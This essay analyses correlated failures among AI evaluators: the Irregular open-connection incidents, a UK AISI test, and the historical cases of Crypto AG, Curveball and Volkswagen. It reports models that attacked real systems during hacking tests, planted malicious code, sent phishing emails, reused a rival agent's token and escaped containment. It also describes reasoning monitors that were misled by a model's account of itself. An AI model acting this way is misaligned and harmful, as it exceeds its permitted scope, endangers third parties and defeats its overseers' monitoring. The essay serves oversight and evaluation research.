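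Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to how Irregular counted incidents. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). He also complained that outside readers could not check anything in the post, because it gave no dates, did not name the people responsible for the repairs, and included no criteria for judging whether the repairs had worked.

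In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) argues that what the press had reported for months as breakouts by different models should be counted as one failure. Constantin reasons that four companies independently losing control of four models would be evidence about the models, whereas one badly configured environment is a supplier management problem.

Both are partly right. Treating the four disclosures as four independent signs that companies can't contain their models would be correlation neglect, because one fault put all four companies' models online. The disclosures are roughly one piece of evidence about containment. But they are several pieces of evidence about behaviour, because the fault doesn't explain what the models did once online. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, while Gemini and Anthropic's research model stopped.

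Outsiders could not tell how many companies shared the fault. When a reporter asked in early August whether other clients had had the same problem, Irregular would not say, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Its spokesperson later said that it had told all the relevant labs in late July, so it must already have known about Google. Irregular wrote in its postmortem that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", yet Google's came five weeks after the postmortem. Irregular may well have owed its clients confidentiality. But a government that wanted to know in August whether Google's tests were independent of Anthropic's could not have found out, and could easily have assumed, wrongly, that Google was unaffected because it had said nothing.

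### From the model's reasoning to everyone who read it

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In their written reasoning, the models repeatedly treated the internet as part of the simulation, and Anthropic considered this an honest and arguably reasonable mistake.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading and conceded that Claude's statements about its beliefs did not justify such strong claims about what it believed. Its researchers had since re-run Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI transcript with different evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single results from the transcript, without the preceding context.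 These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident, because they accepted Mythos 5's account that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's first analysis had reached the same wrong conclusion from the same text. Methods that didn't take the reasoning on trust corrected the error. Live monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably.

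Anthropic's later and much larger search has a similar weakness. A first pass over 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude then read those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but Claude was reading transcripts from models in its own family, and graders tend to be lenient towards models that resemble them.

For anyone outside the company, the July report was a developer assurance. Everyone who relied on it between July 30 and September 9 made the same two mistakes, however carefully they read. They believed that there had been three incidents and that these reflected little on the models themselves. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction, but the missing incident came to light only because its staff had to assemble records for an outside reviewer.

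The Irregular case was still not a false pass, because the exercises measured how well a model could hack, not whether people could trust it. Anthropic's own audits before release came closer to a false pass, since they gave no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated and had no solution inside the permitted network. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, though always after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Any faction that had accepted Mythos 5 because of those audits would have missed the same problem.

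A safety verdict can be out of date before anyone knows it. In a report dated July 9, Meta (2026) rated Muse Spark 1.1's loss-of-control abilities "moderate or lower" and released the model. Irregular did not tell its clients about the break-ins until late July. The rating may still have been right, but nobody who read it that month could have taken into account the break-ins, which were the most relevant thing the model had done.

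### A second testing failure, with another cause

The UK AI Security Institute also had trouble that summer. On July 25 it began a test in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI had to break through three connected artificial networks. The institute deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not specify how they were allowed to use the internet.

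UK AISI later identified 19 events in which models overstepped their limits, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Record reported that Claude Mythos 5 created fake online personas, slipped malicious code into a real software project and tried to trick developers with phishing emails. According to ComplexDiscovery, UK AISI said the attempts had failed and it had found no real-world harm. ComplexDiscovery also warns against confusing such behaviour with a sandbox escape, in which a model breaks out of a sealed environment.

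These three failures happened within a few months and had different causes, so no single precaution would have prevented them all. OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment, Irregular left an environment open by accident, and UK AISI left one open on purpose but did not make the rules clear.

UK AISI noticed the problem after three days and contained it within about an hour, whereas the fault at Irregular lasted for months. The institute's security monitoring had picked up unusual data transfers, evidence that doesn't depend on a model's account of itself. Afterwards, the institute named the models, gave the number of events and the times of detection, and committed to an independent review. The Record contrasts this disclosure with Irregular's vaguer postmortem.

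GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that a rival company's agent, taking the same test, had left in public view. Because one model's actions can affect another's in this way, an evaluator that tests several models with a live connection can't assume that their results are independent, even if each model runs on its own machine.

Two evaluators, with different set-ups and unrelated faults, both saw Mythos 5 attack real systems in pursuit of a test result. The tests were similar in that safeguards were switched off and the model was told to hack. Even so, the evaluators' agreement is better evidence about the model than another report from Irregular would have been.

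### What else rivals share

Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) reports CNBC's judgment that Irregular is one of the few organisations in the world capable of advanced hacking tests on AI, and names METR and Apollo Research as others. Irregular had already played a large part in assessing the hacking abilities of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, released in April 2025.

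The table lists the main shared tools and sources, with a fault in each that could mislead or endanger several users at once. The fault listed for Irregular actually occurred, but some of the others are only possibilities.

| What rivals share | Known users | A fault that could reach them all |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's hacking tests | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | An open connection |
| METR's assessments | The same four companies, UK AISI, the European AI Office | A mistaken way of reading models' behaviour |
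| UK AISI's tests | Anthropic, OpenAI | Unclear limits on what a model may do |
| The Inspect software | UK AISI, Apollo Research, several governments | An error in running or scoring tests |
| The MASK honesty test | Concordia AI, for models from 15 developers | Models that recognise its questions |
| Developers' own records | METR and other outside reviewers | Missing transcripts |

Apollo Research and UK AISI are less independent than their separate names suggest, because Apollo replaced its own testing system with UK AISI's, Inspect. An error in how Inspect recorded a model's answers could therefore affect both evaluators' results. An error in the tests that one of them wrote for Inspect would not affect the other's, so sharing software carries less risk of correlated errors than sharing questions. Inspect's code is also public, which gives outsiders a chance to find faults that they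 would not have had with Irregular's private environments.

METR is becoming the common reviewer of failures as well as of models. OpenAI brought in METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to assess the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic brought in METR to investigate the four incidents at Irregular. A reviewer that sees both companies' records can notice patterns that neither company could see alone. But if METR's staff misunderstand why models behave this way, two of the leading companies may well receive outside advice based on the same mistake.

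METR's review agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These generous terms partly address the complaint that outside reviewers see only what a company selects. But METR still depends on Anthropic for the records, and Anthropic's first search shows that a company can leave something out unintentionally.

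Another weakness of published tests is that models may come to recognise them. In April 2026, Meta (2026) checked whether this had affected the results for its first Muse Spark model and found evidence of changed behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. These were mainly external evaluations with public materials, and Meta suggests that their being public may have contributed. None concerned dangerous abilities or affected the decision to release the model. Twenty evaluations are too few to prove much, but the result is consistent with the concern that a shared test becomes less reliable as more people use it.

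### Across the Pacific, and between governments

American and Chinese evaluators seem to share less than American companies share with one another, and most of what they do share is public. Concordia AI in Beijing runs MASK on both American and Chinese models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory at least knows of Inspect. The companies in the known Irregular cases are all American. A firm like Irregular needs access to unreleased models with their safeguards off, and a company is unlikely to give that access to a firm that works closely with its rivals in a hostile state.

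If American and Chinese factions make the same mistake about an AI, the most likely source is a public benchmark, a published method or a developer's own statement, rather than a contractor's faulty set-up. This gives them some protection against a failure like Irregular's, but it doesn't show how often their verdicts on the same AI would agree. Measuring that would require models with known flaws and evaluators on both sides willing to publish their results.

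Access to models is also unequal. American and British government testers could run Kimi K3 themselves, but Chinese evaluators can't run the strongest American models themselves, so they have to rely more on behavioural tests and on what the developers choose to publish.

Governments that run the same test can get different results. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies. The network reported that small differences in method could affect the results.

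These differences make scores harder to compare, but they belong to the private error, so two institutes that each set up the test themselves have some chance of catching each other's mistakes. Neither would catch a flaw in the questions they both use. A joint verdict can hide disagreements between the institutes, so it would help if each published its own results first.

### Common rules and different tests

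Most remedies that companies proposed after the summer would make evaluators more alike. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes practices that the company has asked every outside organisation to adopt before testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. By default the environment must have no internet access, and evaluators must verify this before every evaluation. They should let the model try to break out under close supervision, confirm that the exercise has a solution, and monitor each run as it happens. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access may turn out to be false.

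Common rules make sense for containment because a single leak can do the damage, so an evaluator with weaker precautions than the rest puts everyone at risk. But a gap in common rules would leave every evaluator with the same weakness. OpenAI's environment was closed to the internet except for a channel for installing software, and its models got out through that channel. Rules that require several separate layers of protection are less vulnerable to such a gap than a rule about a single barrier.

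People disagree more about whether tests should be sealed at all. Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that preventing access was a matter of "basic control measures". But Lahav argues in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that testers can measure a model's abilities properly only under conditions close to the real threat, and real attackers use the internet.

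If Lahav is right, a universal ban on internet access would create its own shared error, because every evaluator would underrate the same models in the same way. Their agreement would then look like strong evidence that the models were safe. A reasonable compromise would be to keep most tests offline and let a few evaluators with proven monitoring test online. Anthropic will consider internet access case by case if the evaluators can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits, which leaves room for such a compromise.

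Proposals for independence have so far focused on who checks the evaluators. Besides the METR reviews, Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta to ask how Irregular's environment was supposed to isolate the model and what standards Meta required. Those are good questions, but asking one client at a time is a slow way to discover that four clients have the same problem. Requiring evaluators to tell a regulator which companies a fault affects would be quicker, and it need not reveal anything else about the tests. Evaluators might object that clients would then tell them less, but clients that withhold details already make faults like this one more likely.

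A company could also lower the risk of a false pass by hiring more evaluators with different methods and combining their verdicts. But each evaluator would need a copy of the model or a connection to it with reduced safeguards, which could give the model another chance to escape. If each evaluator has a 5% chance of a serious containment failure, the chance of at least one failure among five independent evaluators is 23%. Using more evaluators also makes it easier for a company to seek out a lenient verdict, and there may not be enough skilled people to staff five good teams.

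Evaluators could avoid much of that cost by running their own tests, with their own graders, in a shared environment that outside engineers had attacked and inspected. A fault in that environment would affect everyone, as Irregular's did, so the inspection would have to be far more thorough than any client's was in 2026. Irregular promised in August to publish a white paper on best practices for secure testing, but by early November it had not announced a date.

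## Historical cases of rivals and separate assessors relying on one source

There is no recorded case of rival factions accepting a misaligned AI's help because it passed an evaluation they shared, but older cases illustrate the separate mechanisms. Governments at war with each other trusted cipher machines from the same dishonest supplier, Crypto AG. American intelligence agencies mistook one informant, codenamed Curveball, for several. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that could detect the laboratory test regulators relied on. All these errors lasted for years, although somebody noticed signs of trouble well before anyone acted.

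### One supplier to both sides of a war

Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. According to the Crypto Museum, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned it from 1970. The CIA bought out the Germans in the 1990s and continued the operation alone. Most public knowledge of the operation comes from a Washington Post investigation by Greg Miller, which drew on classified CIA and BND histories. The Daily Herald also ran the story as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

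In 1981, when Iran and Iraq were at war, Iran was Crypto AG's second-largest customer and Iraq its fifth-largest. India and Pakistan both bought the firm's machines, as did the South American dictatorships that hunted their opponents together in Operation Condor (National Security Archive, 2020). The Soviet Union and China were suspicious of the firm's Western ties and never bought from it. During the Iran–Iraq war, American agencies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages sent on Crypto machines and could read 80 to 90% of Iran's communications.

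The firm made secure machines for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else. A rigged electronic machine produced characters that looked random but repeated often enough for American code-breakers to find the pattern. The owners wanted weaknesses that were "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and that they could blame on human error if a customer found them. If a buyer and its enemies each ran the usual tests on their rigged machines, they would therefore all get a false pass.

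Crypto AG sold secure machines to some governments and weak ones to others, so one government's secure machine was no evidence that another's was secure. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel), concluded that the firm had never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could check what they bought. Factions that test separate copies of an AI have the same problem unless they can confirm that the copies are identical to each other and to the one in use.

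Several customers became suspicious. In the 1970s Syria complained about its machines, and a Crypto engineer, Peter Frutiger, apparently repaired them without permission. The firm's chief executive fired Frutiger in 1977, after the US National Security Agency (NSA) complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Argentina concluded that its machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War of 1982. It kept buying from Crypto after the firm sent its scientific adviser, who was secretly working for the CIA, to say that the NSA had probably broken an old speech scrambler but that Argentina's main machine was "unbreakable".

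Iran grew more suspicious in 1986, when President Reagan described messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin, because Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines too. Iranian officials questioned a Crypto salesman, Hans Buehler, that year, and in 1992 they arrested him and held him for nine months. But Buehler knew nothing about the firm's owners or the rigging. The firm paid $1 million for his release, and Iran resumed buying almost immediately. After the publicity, at least six other countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts.

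The trade survived partly because Crypto bribed officials and spread rumours about its competitors, and partly because many governments never got round to replacing their machines. Changing supplier might not have helped, because according to the Daily Herald, the CIA secretly acquired a second encryption company and supported a third.

Customers also unintentionally reassured one another. Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur who bought the firm's international business in 2018, had dismissed the allegations as rumours. He assumed that the governments with large contracts had tested the products vigorously and would have left if they had found a fault. If each of 120 governments had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, at least one would find it 99.8% of the time. But the owners had chosen weaknesses that the usual tests would miss, so the governments were likely to miss them together.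 Linde was also wrong to assume that a worried customer would leave, as Iran had shown.

Switzerland's own attempt to settle the matter shows how hard it was to check from outside, and why better access was more useful than another outside opinion would have been. In 1977 Crypto's former head of research told the Swiss federal police about the owners and the rigging. The army's signals office needed a machine that the firm had sold abroad, but didn't get one until 1982, from a neighbouring state. A year later its experts could neither prove nor rule out tampering, though they found that the circuits didn't match the user manual. Two engineers inside the company examined the internal workings of one model and became convinced that they could break its code by comparing just 100 encrypted characters with the original text.

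The police tried again in 1994, questioned Buehler and 20 other people, and still couldn't establish who owned the firm. Yet Swiss foreign intelligence had known since the autumn of 1993. According to the GPDel, the service told the police it had no sign of foreign services behind Crypto, because it wanted to keep using the weak machines to read other countries' messages. A faction that finds a fault in a shared AI evaluation tool may likewise benefit from keeping quiet while its rivals go on trusting the tool. The temptation should be weaker with a misaligned AI, since the damage would spread to the faction that kept the secret, but a faction that underestimated that danger might still keep quiet.

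### One informant who looked like several

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They relied largely on reports of mobile laboratories, which investigators looked for after the invasion but never found. President George W. Bush appointed the Silberman-Robb Commission to explain the agencies' mistakes about Iraqi weapons. Its *Case Study* (2005) traces the claim about mobile laboratories to four people.

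| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | What happened to the source's account |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer | About 100 | The CIA recalled it as fabricated in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | The source took it back in October 2003 |
| A source linked to an Iraqi exile group | 1 | The Pentagon declared the source a fabricator in May 2002 |
| A fourth source | 1 | It later proved "problematic" |

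About 97% of the reports therefore came from one man. But the October assessment attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources", and in January 2003 Bush told Congress it came from "three Iraqi defectors", according to a compilation by Leading to War. This is correlation neglect among people who weigh evidence professionally. The commission noticed the same effect in the president's daily briefings, where repeated articles on one topic seemed to confirm one another even when they all had the same source.

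Three organisations handled Curveball's story, and each left the checking to somebody else. A foreign intelligence service questioned him but wouldn't let the Americans do so. The Pentagon's human intelligence service passed on the reports but regarded itself as a mere "conduit" and thought analysts should decide whether to believe them. The CIA's analysts were satisfied because the reports were detailed and technically plausible. Someone reading the resulting intelligence could easily have thought all three had vouched for him.

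In December 2002 an aide to the CIA's deputy director listed reasons for believing Curveball, including a second émigré's report and pictures confirming that places he described existed. The day before, a CIA officer who doubted him had objected that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to a site, not that he knew of any weapons work there. This was a good objection, because a liar who had visited the site could also have given a description that matched the pictures. She also thought he could have learned some of his facts from public sources.

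The aide also wrote that American contractors had confirmed or replicated the laboratory design and that "it works". Aftergood (2006) reported in *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg looked into this and concluded that nobody had built a working copy. Apparently there were only drawings. A drawing of what Curveball had described could show that his story was coherent, but it couldn't serve as a second source.

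Agreement between governments made the case look stronger still. The aide noted that at a 2001 meeting all the participating intelligence services had judged the core of Curveball's reporting "reliable". They were all judging the same man's statements, and some had doubts that their official verdicts didn't reflect. In April 2002 one foreign service told the CIA that parts of his behaviour seemed "typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators", yet continued to back his reporting officially. That autumn, a representative of the service that handled him told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment.

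The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", because he wrongly assumed that the agencies had plenty of evidence from other sources. He said he couldn't imagine that Curveball was "it". A faction's engineer who finds a fault in one AI test could likewise think it minor if they don't know that all the other verdicts depend on that test.

Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile laboratories took, and two foreign services pointed this out in 2001. CIA analysts set the pictures aside, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. The agencies had more than one method of checking his account, but the people combining the results had already decided what to believe. When CIA officers questioned Curveball in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall. By then, travel records had shown that he was out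 of the country when he claimed to have been working on the weapons.

The system for withdrawing bad evidence also failed. When the Pentagon's service declared the exile group's source a fabricator, it sent out a notice but neither recalled the original report nor attached the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise whose report they were reading. Two months later the report was back in use, and it reached the October assessment and Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. An official who knew of the notice attended two meetings to check the speech but didn't realise that it included the source's claims. For shared AI tests, the remedy would be to record which verdicts depend on which test, so that anyone who withdraws a test can find and correct every verdict that relied on it.

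The Silberman-Robb Commission blamed the error partly on Curveball, but thought the deeper cause was a strong presumption that Iraq was hiding weapons, which made weak evidence seem sufficient. Many foreign services shared that presumption, so more sources might not have prevented the error if the same people had interpreted them. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments.

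### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's software reduced its diesel cars' emissions when it detected the standard laboratory test, in which a car drives on rollers. On the road the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides. Manufacturers' checks on cars in use had not revealed the problem, and neither had the US Environmental Protection Agency's spot checks, which covered only a few dozen vehicles a year.

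The people who made the discovery had hoped to find clean cars. Earlier road measurements in Europe had shown diesels emitting more than expected. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, set out to test diesels sold in the United States to convince European legislators that low emissions were feasible. It commissioned West Virginia University, whose researchers received about $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

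Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable measuring equipment on three diesel cars and drove them over routes with varied conditions. They also tested two of the cars in a California state laboratory to compare the two methods on the same cars. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the American nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

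The researchers took these measurements between March and May 2013 and delivered their report on May 15, 2014. A voluntary recall followed that December. On September 3, 2015, more than two years after the measurements, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to California's regulators that the cars contained a "defeat device".

One reason for the delay is that a gap between the results of two methods doesn't show what caused it. The ICCT lists several innocent or less serious reasons why diesels pollute more on the road, including engine settings, broken equipment, poor maintenance and weak test procedures. In October 2014 it published road measurements of 15 diesel cars over 97 trips, including the American data (ICCT, 2014), so evidence of a wider gap was public almost a year before the admission. A recall was a reasonable response to a technical fault but couldn't show whether there had been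 cheating.

The case also shows a weakness of majority voting. Certification, the manufacturer's later checks and the government's spot checks all gave favourable results, and only the road test gave an unfavourable one. An equally weighted vote would have passed the cars by three to one. Factions that pool their verdicts on an AI should therefore investigate even a single unfavourable result from a different method before they count votes, especially when the results differ by a factor as large as 35.

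Rival manufacturers may have exploited the same test. In a later analysis of European diesels, the ICCT found "suspicious" emissions in 77 to 100% of tests and vehicle averages, which it took as a sign that prohibited devices were likely. The ICCT set the thresholds itself, so this is weaker evidence than Volkswagen's admission. But manufacturers must all pass the same test, so they have the same reason to design for it. AI developers have that reason too, and an AI might learn to recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness, without anyone intending it.

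### What three chosen cases can support

These cases show that the mechanisms occur, but not how often. They are included because somebody eventually found the fault. They therefore leave out shared tools that worked for decades, which could make such failures look too common, and shared faults that nobody has discovered, which could make them look too rare.

These cases also can't show that separate tools would have done better. If every Crypto customer had built its own machine, many might have built weak ones. All three cases also began with people who lied. An honest mistake, like the open connection behind the Irregular incidents, might be easier to find because nobody is trying to hide it, although that one still lasted for months.

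Even the time each error lasted is a poor guide to how long such errors usually go undiscovered. Curveball's reports were not recalled for about four years, and half a century passed between the secret purchase of Crypto AG and the publication of the CIA's account. Known cases exclude faults that are still hidden, so they tend to make discovery look quicker than it is. To estimate how often shared tools fail, researchers would need to choose a set of tools before knowing which ones failed, and follow all of them, including the ones that worked.
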